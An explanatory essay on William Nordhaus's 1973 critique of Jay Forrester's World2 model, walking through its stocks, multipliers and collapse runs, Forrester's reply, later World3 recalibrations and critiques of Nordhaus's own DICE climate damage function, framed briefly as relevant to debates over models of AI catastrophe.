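# Nordhaus's 1973 Critique of Forrester's World Dynamics and Its Use Against Models of AI Catastrophe

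## How Forrester's world model produced a collapse

*World Dynamics* (1971), a book by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) engineer Jay Forrester, describes a computer model of the whole world in which population and living standards rise through the twentieth century and fall in the twenty-first. Forrester concluded that the usual remedies, more industry and more food, would make the outcome worse. In December 1973 William Nordhaus, then a young economist at Yale University, argued in the *Economic Journal* that the model had no data behind it and included no way for people to respond to scarcity. Nordhaus later shared the 2018 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for work on climate and growth, and died on 30 October 2026, aged 85. An obituary, *Bill Nordhaus (1941-2026)* (Decker 2026), opens with the review and presents it as an early statement of two convictions he held throughout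 his career, that theory needs good data and that data need good theory.

A similar dispute now concerns models that estimate a date or probability for disaster from advanced artificial intelligence. Critics object that the estimates rest on assumptions and that the models leave out human responses. Some of these critics cite the 1970s dispute, while others reach the same objection on their own. Whether the earlier criticism also applies to AI models depends in part on how Forrester's equations worked.

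### Stocks, flows and multipliers

Forrester called his method system dynamics, and he came to it from control engineering. According to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), he built the largest digital computer of its time and invented magnetic-core memory before moving to MIT's management school in 1956. There he explained waves of hiring and layoffs as overshoot, caused by managers reacting too late or too strongly to changes in sales.

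A system dynamics model consists of stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which are the rates at which the stocks change. Water in a bath is a stock; the tap and the drain are flows. The computer moves forward in small steps of time and applies one rule to every stock at each step:

new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

The flows are the difficult part. Their size depends on the stocks, often on stocks in a different part of the model, and this dependence is the feedback.

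World2, the model in *World Dynamics*, has only five stocks. Wolfram's *World2*, which documents the software company's version of the model, lists them as population, pollution, natural resources still in the ground, capital (such as factories and machines), and the fraction of capital used in agriculture. Runs start in 1900, and the starting values in Wolfram's *Scenario_1* are 1.65 billion people, 900 billion units of resources and 0.4 billion units of capital, a fifth of it in agriculture. World2 does not separate countries or age groups, and it combines all natural resources, such as copper and coal, into one stock.

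The birth rate shows how a flow works. WorldDynamics, a software project that rebuilds the early world models in code, has transcribed the book's 43 equations and their tables. In words, the equation for births is:

births per year = population × normal birth rate × food multiplier × material multiplier × crowding multiplier × pollution multiplier

The normal birth rate is 0.04, or 40 births a year per thousand people. The computer reads each multiplier off a curve, and Forrester drew the curves largely by judgement. The food multiplier is 0 with no food, 1 at the normal ration and 2 at four times the normal ration. The material multiplier falls from 1.2 in complete poverty to 0.7 at four times the normal standard of living, so richer people have fewer children. Crowding and pollution both lower births. With the starting values for 1900, the four multipliers are about 1.02, 1.14, 1.03 and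 1.02. Multiplied together, they raise the birth rate to about 49 per thousand, or some 81 million births in the first year.

Deaths follow the same pattern with their own four curves. Because the factors multiply, a single very bad one can overwhelm the rest.

### The resource loop

Resources are the only physical stock in World2 with no inflow. Each person uses up more of them as the standard of living rises, consuming one unit per year at the normal standard and 1.8 units at twice that standard. At the normal rate, 3.6 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1970, would exhaust the original stock in 250 years.

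In Forrester's model, resource depletion lowers living standards long before resources run out. A curve he called the natural-resource-extraction multiplier makes capital less useful as the remaining fraction of resources falls, on the assumption that people extract the easiest deposits first. In WorldDynamics' listing, the multiplier is 1 with the whole stock left, 0.85 with three quarters, 0.5 with half, 0.15 with a quarter and 0 with none. It applies to all non-farm capital, not just to mining. The material standard of living is non-farm capital per person times this multiplier, on a scale where 1 is normal.

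Investment depends in turn on the standard of living, since poor people save little. Take a world with two units of capital per person and the normal share of it in farming. The listed curves, with Wolfram's constants for investment (0.05 units per person at the normal standard) and for wear (2.5 per cent of capital a year), give the following:

| Resources left | Multiplier | Standard of living | New capital per person per year | Capital worn out per person per year |
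|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2.0 | 0.090 | 0.050 |
| Three quarters | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.078 | 0.050 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| A quarter | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.050 |

(Anyone checking this against WorldDynamics will find the food multiplier in its investment equation. That looks like a misprint, because the next line defines an investment multiplier that no other equation uses.)

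As capital accumulates, living standards rise, and a growing population uses more resources per person. The resource stock falls, the multiplier falls with it, and the same factories produce less. Investment shrinks until it no longer covers wear, at about the halfway mark in this example, and then capital itself declines. Deaths rise because the death multiplier for material conditions goes from 1 at the normal standard of living to 1.8 at half that standard and 3 at zero. Poverty slows the use of resources, so the decline tapers. But no equation lets the stock recover, and none lets a rising ore price encourage the use of substitutes, an omission central to Nordhaus's review.

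### The standard run and its variants

Forrester described the results in *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971, revised 1995), a paper that grew out of his testimony to a committee of the US Congress. In the standard run, quality of life, an index that multiplies together scores for material goods, food, crowding and pollution, peaks in the 1950s. By 2020 it has fallen far enough to stop population growth, although births and deaths respond to the index's components rather than to the index itself. According to the figure captions in WorldDynamics' *Source code documentation*, resource use and investment both peak about 2010, but investment stays above wear until 2040, so capital keeps growing until then. After that, population declines gradually along with capital.

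Forrester adjusted the model so that its paths, starting from estimates for 1900, pass through estimated conditions in 1970. Even if the population had been at its 1970 level since 1900 and had consumed at the normal rate, it would have used only about 250 billion of the 900 billion units of natural resources. The fit to history therefore tests the extraction curve only where most of the resources remain, while the decline comes from the part of the curve where less remains.

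Forrester also tested whether technology that saves resources would prevent the collapse. He cut the use of resources after 1970 by 75 per cent at the same standard of living, which makes the remaining stock go four times as far. The collapse was far more violent than in the standard run. Population peaked in 2030 and fell to one sixth of the peak within twenty years. Resources no longer limited industry, so it grew until pollution caused the collapse.

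In World2, nature takes longer to absorb pollution as pollution builds up. Absorption takes under a year at the 1970 level, five years at twenty times that level, and twenty years at sixty times. The amount removed each year is the stock of pollution divided by the absorption time. It peaks at about four times the whole 1970 stock, when pollution is at twenty times the 1970 level, and then falls. A population of 1970's size with three units of capital per person emits 5.4 times the 1970 stock every year, which is more than nature can remove at that peak. Pollution therefore keeps building up, and past the peak each increase reduces the amount removed. At sixty times the 1970 level, pollution multiplies deaths by about nine and cuts births to a tenth.

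Writers on the subject also mention a run with twice the resources, which comes from World3, the larger model that followed *World Dynamics*. None of the captions for *World Dynamics* describes such a run. American Scientist reports that doubling the resources in World3 raises industrial output, which causes runaway pollution a few decades later. According to Wolfram, when the 2004 version of World3 is run with doubled resources and better extraction technology, industry grows for about twenty more years before extraction costs stop it.

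Other remedies in World2 did not prevent a crisis either. With 20 per cent more investment from 1970, the pollution crisis came before resources ran short. When Forrester also halved the normal birth rate, population fell at first, then rose again as life improved, and the crisis arrived at about the same time. He found a stable world by cutting five normal rates at once: investment by 40 per cent, births and pollution by 50 per cent, resource use by 75 per cent and food production by 20 per cent. Quality of life then rose by about half, and growth ended.

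### Forrester's case for the method

Forrester argued that people should be willing to act on such a model because they already act on worse ones. Nobody can hold a real city or country in their head, so people make decisions and legislators pass laws using mental models, which are vague and incomplete and shift in the course of a conversation. The builder of a computer model has to write down every assumption, so others can examine it. The computer then works out what the assumptions imply when they interact, which Forrester thought the human mind does badly. In his work with troubled companies, he had found that managers usually described their own policies correctly, and that simulating those policies often produced the same problems the managers complained of.

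Forrester also concluded, against most economists, that the main obstacle to understanding social systems was people's inability to see the consequences of what they already knew, rather than a shortage of data. He did not derive his models statistically from past figures, and he regarded the individual assumptions in World2 as plausible and hardly controversial. In the preface to *World Dynamics*, quoted by the economist Walter Hecox in *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976), Forrester said he had more confidence in this model than in any other available to him, and invited those with a better one to set it out in equal detail.

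Nordhaus granted part of this in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, a Spanish-language book on the growth debate. He said the MIT group's real contribution was its attempt to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression. I think most modellers would agree that the case for writing assumptions down is strong, but it gives no reason to believe any particular curve a model produces.

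Forrester said that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. *Limits to Simulated Growth* (Recht, 2026) adds that if small changes in a system can have large and unexpected effects, as Forrester held, then so can one poor choice by the modeller. The extraction and absorption curves are both choices of that kind.

### World2, World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

World2 and *The Limits to Growth* have a common origin, and critics and defenders often treat them as one thing. In June 1970 Forrester went to Bern for a meeting of the Club of Rome, a private group worried about what it called the predicament of mankind. He sketched a world model on the flight home and had a first version, World1, ready for the Club's visit to MIT in July. He then developed it alone into World2, which he published in *World Dynamics*.

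Dennis Meadows, Forrester's colleague and former student, led the Club's own project. With a team of seventeen and money from the Volkswagen Foundation, he extended World2 into World3, and the results appeared in March 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*. The book sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist, and Hecox describes a publicity campaign around its launch that *World Dynamics* never had.

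World3 has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. It divides people by age and tracks arable land. Its builders worked harder than Forrester to estimate their numbers, though American Scientist finds huge uncertainties in them and no statistical analysis of the errors. World2 was easier for readers to check, because Forrester printed all of it in his book. *The Limits to Growth* gave only World3's results, as Wolfram notes, and the equations came out in a separate technical volume in 1974.

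Nordhaus criticized World2 equation by equation. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, reads the review as an attack on that book too, and Nordhaus himself cited the review in 1975 for his objections to both kinds of model. His general complaints, such as those about prices and substitution, may well apply to both, but a fault in one of World2's curves is not necessarily a fault in World3, the book's model.

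### The title of the review

Economists would have recognised the title of Nordhaus's review, "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", as an allusion to Tjalling Koopmans's "Measurement Without Theory". Koopmans's 1947 paper reviewed a large statistical study of business cycles by Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell. He complained that they had gathered and averaged a mass of figures without any theory of how people's economic behaviour produced them, and that such figures could not be used to predict the effects of a policy. Nordhaus made the opposite complaint about Forrester, who had a theory of 43 equations but had not measured the things it described. Koopmans was Nordhaus's colleague at Yale, and Krugman (2026), in *RIP Bill Nordhaus*, remembers taking an undergraduate seminar on the economics of exhaustible resources that the two taught together.

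## Nordhaus's charges and Forrester's reply

Nordhaus's review circulated privately in Europe and North America before the *Economic Journal* printed it, and Forrester had an answer ready by then. The Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans interviewed both men for *On Growth* (1974). Forrester told him that Nordhaus alleged three major and three minor errors in *World Dynamics*, and that each charge rested on Nordhaus's own mistake, such as confusing a function with its derivative or reading a variable in the wrong units. According to Hecox, Forrester's full reply, written with Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass, appeared in *Policy Sciences* in June 1974.

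Nobody has documented why the reply appeared in a different journal from the review. Ugo Bardi writes in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018) that the editor of the *Economic Journal* refused it. But an extract from his 2011 book, printed below the article, says that no record shows Forrester offered the reply there, and calls a refusal only probable. A recent essay by eoinaldo, *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, mentions an allegation that Forrester had no right of reply, and traces it to Myrtveit's *The World Model Controversy* (2005).

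### No relationship drawn from data

Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships in World2. "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies," he wrote, in italics. He added that most scientists would check either a model's assumptions or its predictions before declaring it true, whereas Forrester was content if the assumptions seemed plausible to him. Nordhaus also thought that forecasting 130 years ahead lacked humility, given how badly long-run economic forecasts had done. The economist Steve Keen quotes these passages in an article reprinted in *Testimony of Chuck Willer* (2023), mainly to use them against Nordhaus's own work on climate.

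The charge is slightly too strong if taken literally. In *Models of Doom* (1973), a critique by researchers at the University of Sussex, the mathematical physicist Sam Cole looked for real data in World2 and found two figures, the world's population in 1900 and in 1970. eoinaldo, who reports this, also counts only 13 references in *World Dynamics*, most to Forrester's own work and none to an economist's.

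Bardi defends Forrester by arguing that he did calibrate the model, meaning that he chose its numbers to make the output match observed history, but left the historical data out of his graphs. He adds that Nordhaus's sentence covers the variables and relationships but not the constants, some of which came from real figures. On the relationships, Bardi points out that Newton did not derive the law of gravitation by fitting curves to data either. Newton proposed a law he thought plausible, worked out the orbits it implied, and compared them with the planets' observed orbits.

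The comparison with Newton is fair as a point about method, since a modeller may get a relationship from anywhere as long as it is tested afterwards. But Newton could test one simple law against many years of observations of several planets, while Forrester had to test 22 curves against a single history of seventy years. Many different sets of curves could have reproduced the same two population figures.

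As a harder test, the Sussex group started World2 in 1850 instead of 1900, and it produced a collapse in 1970. This suggests that the model's agreement with history between 1900 and 1970 depended a good deal on the choice of starting point. The run does not prove any particular curve wrong, because its starting values for 1850 are also guesses.

### The birth-rate figure

Nordhaus used data most directly in a figure on population. He plotted population data from several countries against income and added a curve from World2. To get a single curve, he held population density, pollution and food per person constant and increased only non-food consumption, which he treated as equivalent to gross national product (GNP). He concluded that Forrester had the relationship backwards. He told Oltmans that almost every empirical study had found that population growth declines with affluence, whereas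 Forrester had it increasing.

Richer people in World2 have fewer children, but Forrester's reply describes the curve as the *net* birth rate (births minus deaths), and deaths in World2 fall faster than births as people leave poverty. With Forrester's normal death rate of 28 per thousand and every multiplier except those for material conditions set to 1, there are 44 births and 50 deaths per thousand people at half the normal standard of living, 40 and 28 at the normal standard, and 28 and 14 at four times the normal standard. Population growth rises from minus 6 per thousand to plus 12 and then plus 14, so these curves alone do not produce the slowdown in population growth seen in rich countries.

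Forrester, Low and Mass replied that one cannot compare a single curve with data in which food, crowding and pollution also differ between countries and change over time. They ran the whole model, plotted its birth rate against GNP, and got a pattern that Bardi calls qualitatively consistent with the historical data. According to Resilience, Myrtveit later re-examined the question and agreed.

Nordhaus's comparison would refute the curve only if the countries he plotted were alike in food, crowding and pollution, which they were not. But correcting for the differences might not always help Forrester. People in rich countries usually eat better, and in World2 more food means more births, so correcting for food would make the mismatch worse. Correcting for crowding and pollution would reduce it in countries that had more of both.

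Forrester's comparison shows that the model as a whole can produce a falling birth rate, so Nordhaus's data do not refute it. But the birth rate in World2 can fall either because people get richer or because the world gets more crowded and polluted, and a match with the data does not show which is the cause. The forecast depends on the cause, because economic growth eventually relieves the pressure if affluence itself slows population growth, whereas crowding and pollution bring relief only when conditions are already bad.

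Country-level data at the time increasingly supported Nordhaus. Hecox quotes a 1972 critique that found fertility had begun to decline in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate figures, but he notes that population would still grow much larger before such a decline took effect.

### Twice the furnaces and twice the ore

Nordhaus next objected to how World2 treats production. He wrote that doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields in the model quadruples the output of pig iron. Economists normally expect constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles the output.

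Non-farm output does quadruple if capital doubles and resources go from half the original stock to all of it, because the change in resources doubles the extraction multiplier. But the multiplier depends on the fraction of the original stock that is left, not on the amount. Two half-depleted worlds put together would still be half depleted, and would produce exactly twice as much as one. Nordhaus's objection therefore holds when comparing an early and a late stage of the same world, but not when doubling the world itself.

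Bardi instead defends the model by saying that Nordhaus looked at one equation in isolation, and that its interaction with all the others ensures correct returns to scale. This does not answer Nordhaus's point. The other equations determine next year's capital and ore, and how much of the capital goes into farming. Once those quantities are given, no other equation changes this year's non-farm output.

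A more serious problem is that output in World2 depends on the ore still in the ground. A real steelworks runs on the ore delivered to it, but in World2 the ore extracted each year is not an input to production. Population and the standard of living determine how much ore is used, and nobody in the model can keep up production by getting more out of each tonne.

Forrester's justification to Oltmans was that poorer deposits take more capital, energy and labour to exploit, and that this extra effort lowers the standard of living. It is reasonable to model this effect, but on this reading a multiplier of 0.5 means that the extra effort uses up half of what non-farm capital would otherwise produce. Economists could have compared such a figure with actual mining and drilling costs, and with how those costs had changed as deposits ran down, which connects the complaint about structure to the complaint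 about data.

### Prices, substitution and technical progress

Nordhaus's broadest complaint was that nobody in World2 reacts to scarcity. He wrote that Forrester's human society is "a population of insentient beings", unable to invent birth control or synthetic materials and without prices to ration scarce goods. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022), a history of how global models treat technology, quotes the passage.

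World2 lacks price feedback. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises. Manufacturers then use less of it or recycle it, and some switch to another material, which economists call substitution. The high price also makes it worth looking for new deposits and new techniques. World2 combines all resources into a single stock, so it cannot represent substitution, such as a move from petroleum to fusion. Nordhaus told Oltmans that petroleum would probably run out long before resources in general, but that the materials for several fusion processes were practically unlimited.

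Forrester answered that prices don't create land or minerals. He said they determine who gets what is left, and that people who can't afford the high price go without. He quoted Henry Wallich, a Yale economist like Nordhaus, who doubted that markets would foresee distant shortages and noted that the prices of most natural resources did not reflect them. Forrester thought the extraction multiplier already covered the move to poorer deposits, and he expected that adding prices and money would make the system less stable.

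The doubt about foresight is a good one, since a price that rises too late may not prevent a shortage. But World2 omits the response to scarcity altogether rather than delaying it. Its extraction multiplier represents the cost of scarcity but not what people do to reduce that cost. The resources needed for a given standard of living stay the same however scarce they become, unless the modeller changes the number.

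Nordhaus did not think prices solved everything. He told Oltmans that prices had failed to protect the atmosphere, because clean air and water are public goods, and that people might have to rely on politics instead. This limits the price argument. When Forrester cut resource use by 75 per cent, pollution caused the collapse, and higher ore prices would not have prevented it. The relevant responses would be regulation or spending on cleaner production, and World2 has no equation for either. Nordhaus also complained that the model had no political system.

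Nordhaus cited studies by John Kendrick and Edward Denison which found that output per unit of input had risen 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for a century, and he said that Forrester had left this technological progress out entirely. Forrester was surprised by the criticism. *World Dynamics* states that capital includes education and the results of scientific research, and he thought it reasonable to combine them with machinery because knowledge, like machinery, builds on itself, decays and raises the standard of living.

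The equations partly support him. Economists usually assume that adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains if nothing else improves. In World2, with resources held constant, doubling non-farm capital per person doubles the material standard of living, as one might expect if knowledge grew along with the machines. But this kind of knowledge can only increase output. It never reduces the ore used or the pollution produced by a given amount of capital, and it is lost as the factories wear out once investment fails.

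Dennis Meadows and his colleagues gave a more principled defence of the corresponding choice in World3. According to Cassen and Cointe, they were uneasy about basing society's future on technologies that nobody had yet invented and whose side effects nobody could assess. That is a sensible rule for policy, where one may want to plan for bad luck, but it is less suitable for a forecast. People have kept inventing things for as long as anyone has measured productivity, so leaving out future inventions is also a strong assumption.

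### Reruns with changed assumptions

Several critics tried sensitivity analysis, rerunning a model with different assumptions to see which ones most affect the result. Nordhaus built a simplified version of World2 because he thought nobody could understand a model with so many non-linear relations. When he replaced rapid population growth with zero growth or a slight decline, people in the model became richer than ever before.

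This result can be reconciled with Forrester's own test, in which lower births did not prevent a crisis. Forrester lowered only the *normal* birth rate and kept the curves that make population grow faster as conditions improve, whereas Nordhaus removed that response. The disputed figure concerns this relationship between affluence and population growth, and lowering the normal birth rate does not settle that dispute. Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, made much the same criticism in 1973, objecting that population in Forrester's model grew with income and that changing the assumptions would change the conclusions.

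Technology had a similarly large effect. Cassen and Cointe report that both Nordhaus and the Sussex group found that small changes in the rate of technical progress changed the models' behaviour, in some cases enough to remove the collapse. This is not surprising, because a small annual improvement compounds over a century.

In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND Corporation paper, Allen (1975) examined two further modifications of the world model and the standards applied in each to judge the model's usefulness for policy. Allen concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for using the model as a policy tool, and that such models needed much more scientific work before policymakers could rely on them.

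Forrester had recommended acting on World2 because it was the best model available. That recommendation is harder to defend if modest changes to unmeasured assumptions reverse the model's outcome. But these reruns don't prove that the world is safe, because a critic who assumes steady technical progress and gets steady growth has also assumed most of the answer.

### How much depends on the elasticity

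The argument over substitution depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers replace one input with another. If it is 1, when ore becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to other inputs, producers use 1 per cent less ore relative to those inputs. If it is 0.5, they use only half a per cent less.

The following example is an illustration, and neither Nordhaus nor Forrester used these figures. Suppose that resources account for 5 per cent of the value of output. Let *R* be the resource input as a fraction of its original level, and keep all other inputs and technology unchanged. Output, starting at 1, is then:

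elasticity of 1: output = *R*^0.05

elasticity of 0.5: output = 1 ÷ (0.05/*R* + 0.95)

| Cut in resource input | Output lost, elasticity 1 | Output lost, elasticity 0.5 | Resources' share of output value, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 11% | 31% | 34% |
| 99% | 21% | 83% | 84% |

With an elasticity of 1, resources' share of the value of output stays at 5 per cent however scarce they become, and an economy that loses 99 per cent of them still produces about four fifths of its previous output. If the elasticity is 0.5, the scarce input takes a growing share of the value of output until it holds back nearly everything else. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) himself states the general rule that the share of the slowest-growing input tends towards the whole when the elasticity is below one.

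Technical progress can make up for these losses, but larger losses take much longer. At 1.5 per cent a year, the low end of the range Nordhaus quoted, recovery would take about 15 years from a loss of 21 per cent and about 120 years from a loss of 83 per cent. An economist who believes in substitution and progress can still get something close to a collapse if the elasticity is low enough and resources decline fast enough.

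So Nordhaus needed evidence as well. He told Oltmans that he and James Tobin, a colleague at Yale, had fitted models of one or two equations to US data and tested different forms of the functions, though he called this a very preliminary exercise. He was probably referring to the work in Nordhaus and Tobin's *Is Growth Obsolete?* (1972). Forrester had not fitted his extraction curve to data. But the United States had never had its resources cut to a hundredth of their usual level, and for the moderate shortages that have occurred, the two elasticities imply similar losses. A loss of 3.4 per cent is hard to distinguish from one of 4.8 per cent in national statistics, because so much else changes at the same time.

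## How the world model and Nordhaus's own models fared later

World2's forecast has not held up. In its standard run, the world's material standard of living peaks in 1990 and population stops growing by 2020. But average incomes have risen a good deal since 1990, and world population passed eight billion in 2022 and is still growing. Nordhaus pointed out the predicted 1990 peak in his review, in a passage that Steve Keen quotes in the article reprinted by Willer.

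Later researchers have mostly tested World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. Their results show how far matching history justifies trust in a model of this kind, but they don't settle whether Nordhaus was right about particular curves in World2.

### World3 against the data

World3's early dates have also passed without the declines it projected. In the baseline run of its 1992 update, as Nordhaus describes it, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over three decades, while industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then shrinks by about 4 per cent a year. Food supply per person rose instead. Defenders reply that the runs show patterns of behaviour and were never meant to predict dates. The Australian researcher Graham Turner found that the world was closely following the business-as-usual run. According to Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon*, the economy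 in that run grows until about 2015.

Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated Turner's exercise with the 2004 version of World3 and got a different answer. She compared ten variables in four runs with data available in 2019. The first run, business as usual, continues historical trends. The second doubles the resources, the third adds very fast technical progress to the doubled resources, and the fourth also changes society's priorities, with smaller families and a deliberate limit on industrial output. The variables were population, births, deaths, food, industrial output, services, pollution, remaining resources, human welfare and ecological footprint. Herrington counted a variable as fitting if the model came within 20 per cent of its latest level and of its path since about 1990, and within 50 per cent of its latest five-year change.

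Nearly all the levels passed in all four runs, except on one of the two measures of pollution, where the model was about 65 per cent too high. The fast-technology run fitted best on seven variables, doubled resources on six, business as usual on four and changed priorities on three, with ties counted for every run involved. The fast-technology and doubled-resources runs hardly differ before 2020, but fast technology ends in a moderate decline and doubled resources in a collapse. Herrington set the resource stocks in the business-as-usual and doubled-resources runs to 1 in 1900, so their curves for remaining resources are identical. The comparison therefore can't show which stock is closer to the truth.

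A good fit before the turning point is weak evidence for the collapse. During the growth years, World3's output depends mainly on two loops, in which more people have more children and more capital allows more investment. The mechanisms that end growth are still weak then, as they were in World2, so anyone who had extended the trends of 1990 would have matched much of the same data without predicting a collapse.

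The five-year changes are more informative, since growth in a model run close to its peak should already be slowing. By Herrington's figures, industrial output per person in the business-as-usual run had almost stopped changing while actual output was still rising. Food per person moved in the wrong direction in all four runs. She cautions that percentage errors become very large when a variable barely moves, as with food, but this doesn't explain the wrong direction.

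### Recalibrating World3

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, varied 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series, most of them covering fifty years. A computer varied one parameter at a time, kept whichever value most reduced the average error, and started again. The error was 18 per cent lower than in the business-as-usual scenario. Industrial output, pollution and services fitted much better, food and resources slightly worse, and the error for human welfare doubled.

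Some of the changes were large:

| Parameter | Listed default | Recalibrated value |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before persistent pollution spreads | 20 years | 116 years |
| Fraction of potential workers in the labour force | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Initial resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |
| Time to develop urban and industrial land | 10 years | 0.5 years |

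A labour force can't include 102 per cent of the people who could join it. The search probably produced this number because it offsets a mistake elsewhere in the model, and a better fit obtained this way is weak evidence for the equations.

In the recalibrated run, resource depletion still causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030. *Exploring the Viability of the Updated World3 Model* (Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker, 2025) reports that the collapse comes fifty years later than before, but in Nebel and colleagues' results only the peak of pollution moves that far. Nebel and colleagues consider the model valid only while the curves are rising, because they expect people to reorganise the economy once a collapse begins. They also say that the timing of the peak is unreliable.

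Even so, the date is close enough to check. Ugo Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, writes that such models are not predictions but can start to work as predictive tools as the future they describe approaches. Berndt Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, uses motor vehicle production as a stand-in for the whole economy and concludes that world industry is now at its peak. Broader figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) show industrial output still growing in the first quarter of 2026, with almost all of the growth in emerging and developing economies. There is no sign of the peak yet, but this doesn't refute the recalibrated run, because the predicted window has four years left.

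*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) describes the general problem that a model with so many starting values and parameters to validate can't support robust long-term predictions. It also gives the supporters' reply that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. The strength of that reply depends on the range of assumptions they tried.

### Nordhaus's 1992 estimate

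Nordhaus had made this point about the range of assumptions in *Lethal Model 2*. Instead of rerunning World3 with new numbers, he built a much smaller growth model, in which labour, capital, land and natural resources produce output. He listed four conditions that each lead to stagnation or decline if technology stands still. In the first two, resources or land have no good substitute. In the third, population grows whenever incomes rise. In the fourth, pollution accumulates in fixed proportion to output until it reaches a catastrophic threshold. He argued that World3 met all four conditions and that doubling its resources or farm output removed none of them, so its runs could be expected to keep collapsing.

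Then Nordhaus made two changes. He set the elasticity of substitution to 1 and let technology improve every year. With land and resources each earning a tenth of income, living standards now rise if:

annual technical progress > 0.2 × population growth + 0.1 × annual fall in resource use

If population grows by 1 per cent a year and resource use falls by 0.5 per cent, the threshold for technical progress is 0.25 per cent a year. Rich countries had historically achieved 1 to 2 per cent. But in the same model, progress slightly below the threshold leads to decline towards extinction, while progress slightly above it lets living standards grow for ever. Nordhaus concluded that the dispute was empirical, and that critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic outcome impossible. He added that prices can signal absolute scarcity but can't prevent it, which is close to what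 Forrester had told Oltmans.

The criticism that World3 leaves out technical progress applies less well to the later versions. According to Herrington, the fast-technology run assumes that technology in areas such as pollution control improves by 4 per cent a year, and output still declines because the technology becomes expensive.

To measure the effect of limits, Nordhaus compared growth from 1980 to 2050 with growth in an imaginary world where resources stayed abundant at current prices. The difference is the drag:

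| Source of drag | Percentage points of growth lost per year |
|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 0.029 |
| Land | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 0.029 |
| Local pollution | 0.044 |
| Total | 0.31 |

In the rich countries this would slow growth in output per person from 1.6 to about 1.3 per cent a year. Nordhaus also looked at US resource prices relative to wages, which should rise if resources are becoming scarce. For coal, oil and the major minerals, these prices fell for most of the century before 1970, then largely stopped falling. The data therefore showed little sign of a turn towards scarcity, but were somewhat less reassuring than a century-long average would suggest.

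The economists who discussed the paper mostly agreed with it. Robert Stavins thought that overshoot and collapse could happen to some living resources, such as whales, because a species can die out once its numbers fall below a minimum, and because nobody owns it and no price discourages overuse. Martin Weitzman objected that spending on pollution control understates what a damaged environment costs, perhaps by a factor of two or three. He didn't think this would reverse the conclusion, but he would have put a wider margin of error around it. He also noted that economists a century earlier had expected growth to end, and that the profession could change its mind again.

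In the paper, Nordhaus also remarks that there seemed to have been some attempt to calibrate a few equations, such as those for population. Bardi reads this as a retreat from his 1973 charge, but the remark is about *The Limits to Growth* and the charge was about *World Dynamics*, so Nordhaus could consistently hold both views.

### The damage function in DICE

Nordhaus's entry for greenhouse warming was itself a compromise between rough estimates. He took 2 per cent of income in 2050 as a reasonable figure, given studies that put the damage at 0 to 2 per cent and the cost of preventing it at 1 to 5 per cent. The same difficulty runs through DICE, the climate-economy model for which he is best known. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a damage function converts the temperature back into lost output. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists'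 erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, give the 2018 version:

fraction of output lost = 0.00227 × (warming in °C)²

This comes to about 2 per cent of output at 3°C of warming and 8 per cent at 6°C. The coefficient was 0.00284 in 2008, and each later revision lowered it.

Keen applies the title of the 1973 review to Nordhaus himself, saying that he made up numbers to support an existing belief. Keen traces the numbers to a 1991 paper, in which Nordhaus classed 87 per cent of US output, including all of manufacturing, mining and finance, as negligibly affected by climate. Nordhaus put the measurable loss from 3°C of warming at a quarter of a per cent of income. He raised this to about 1 per cent to cover what he had left out, called the adjustment ad hoc, and gave 2 per cent as his hunch for the upper limit.

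Other economists estimated damages from warming by comparing warm and cold places today. Keen shows the weakness of this method with US states, whose incomes vary only slightly with temperature. Florida can trade with cooler states and buy their food, so its income is weak evidence of what happens when the whole planet warms.

A smooth curve also leaves out tipping points, at which part of the climate system shifts abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus justified leaving them out by citing a 2008 survey by Timothy Lenton and others, which he read as finding no critical tipping point within 300 years below 3°C of warming. Lenton, a co-author of the 2021 critique, disagrees with that reading. He and his colleagues had warned in the survey that Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet could pass their thresholds this century, at 0.5 to 2°C of warming. The 300 years referred to how long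 the ice sheet would take to melt after passing its threshold.

Nordhaus did once include catastrophe in his damage estimates. He assumed that the shutdown of a major Atlantic current would reduce world output by 25 to 30 per cent, and gave such a loss a probability of 0.6 per cent at 3°C of warming. This risk accounted for about half of his estimated damages at that level of warming, so the total depended heavily on a probability that nobody could measure.

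Decker defends DICE on the grounds that its parts are separate and each passes a single number to the next. Anyone who doubts the damage function can replace it and see what changes, which is hard to do in a model where everything affects everything else. Keen and colleagues report in their own review that adding tipping points to DICE can raise the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon more than eightfold, which supports him. Some of the underlying work is also empirical. Nordhaus and two colleagues used the value of farmland to estimate damage to agriculture, because land prices reflect a farmer's freedom to switch crops. But Decker concedes that the numbers have always been "shakily identified", and that too many still come from the fact that hot countries are poorer.

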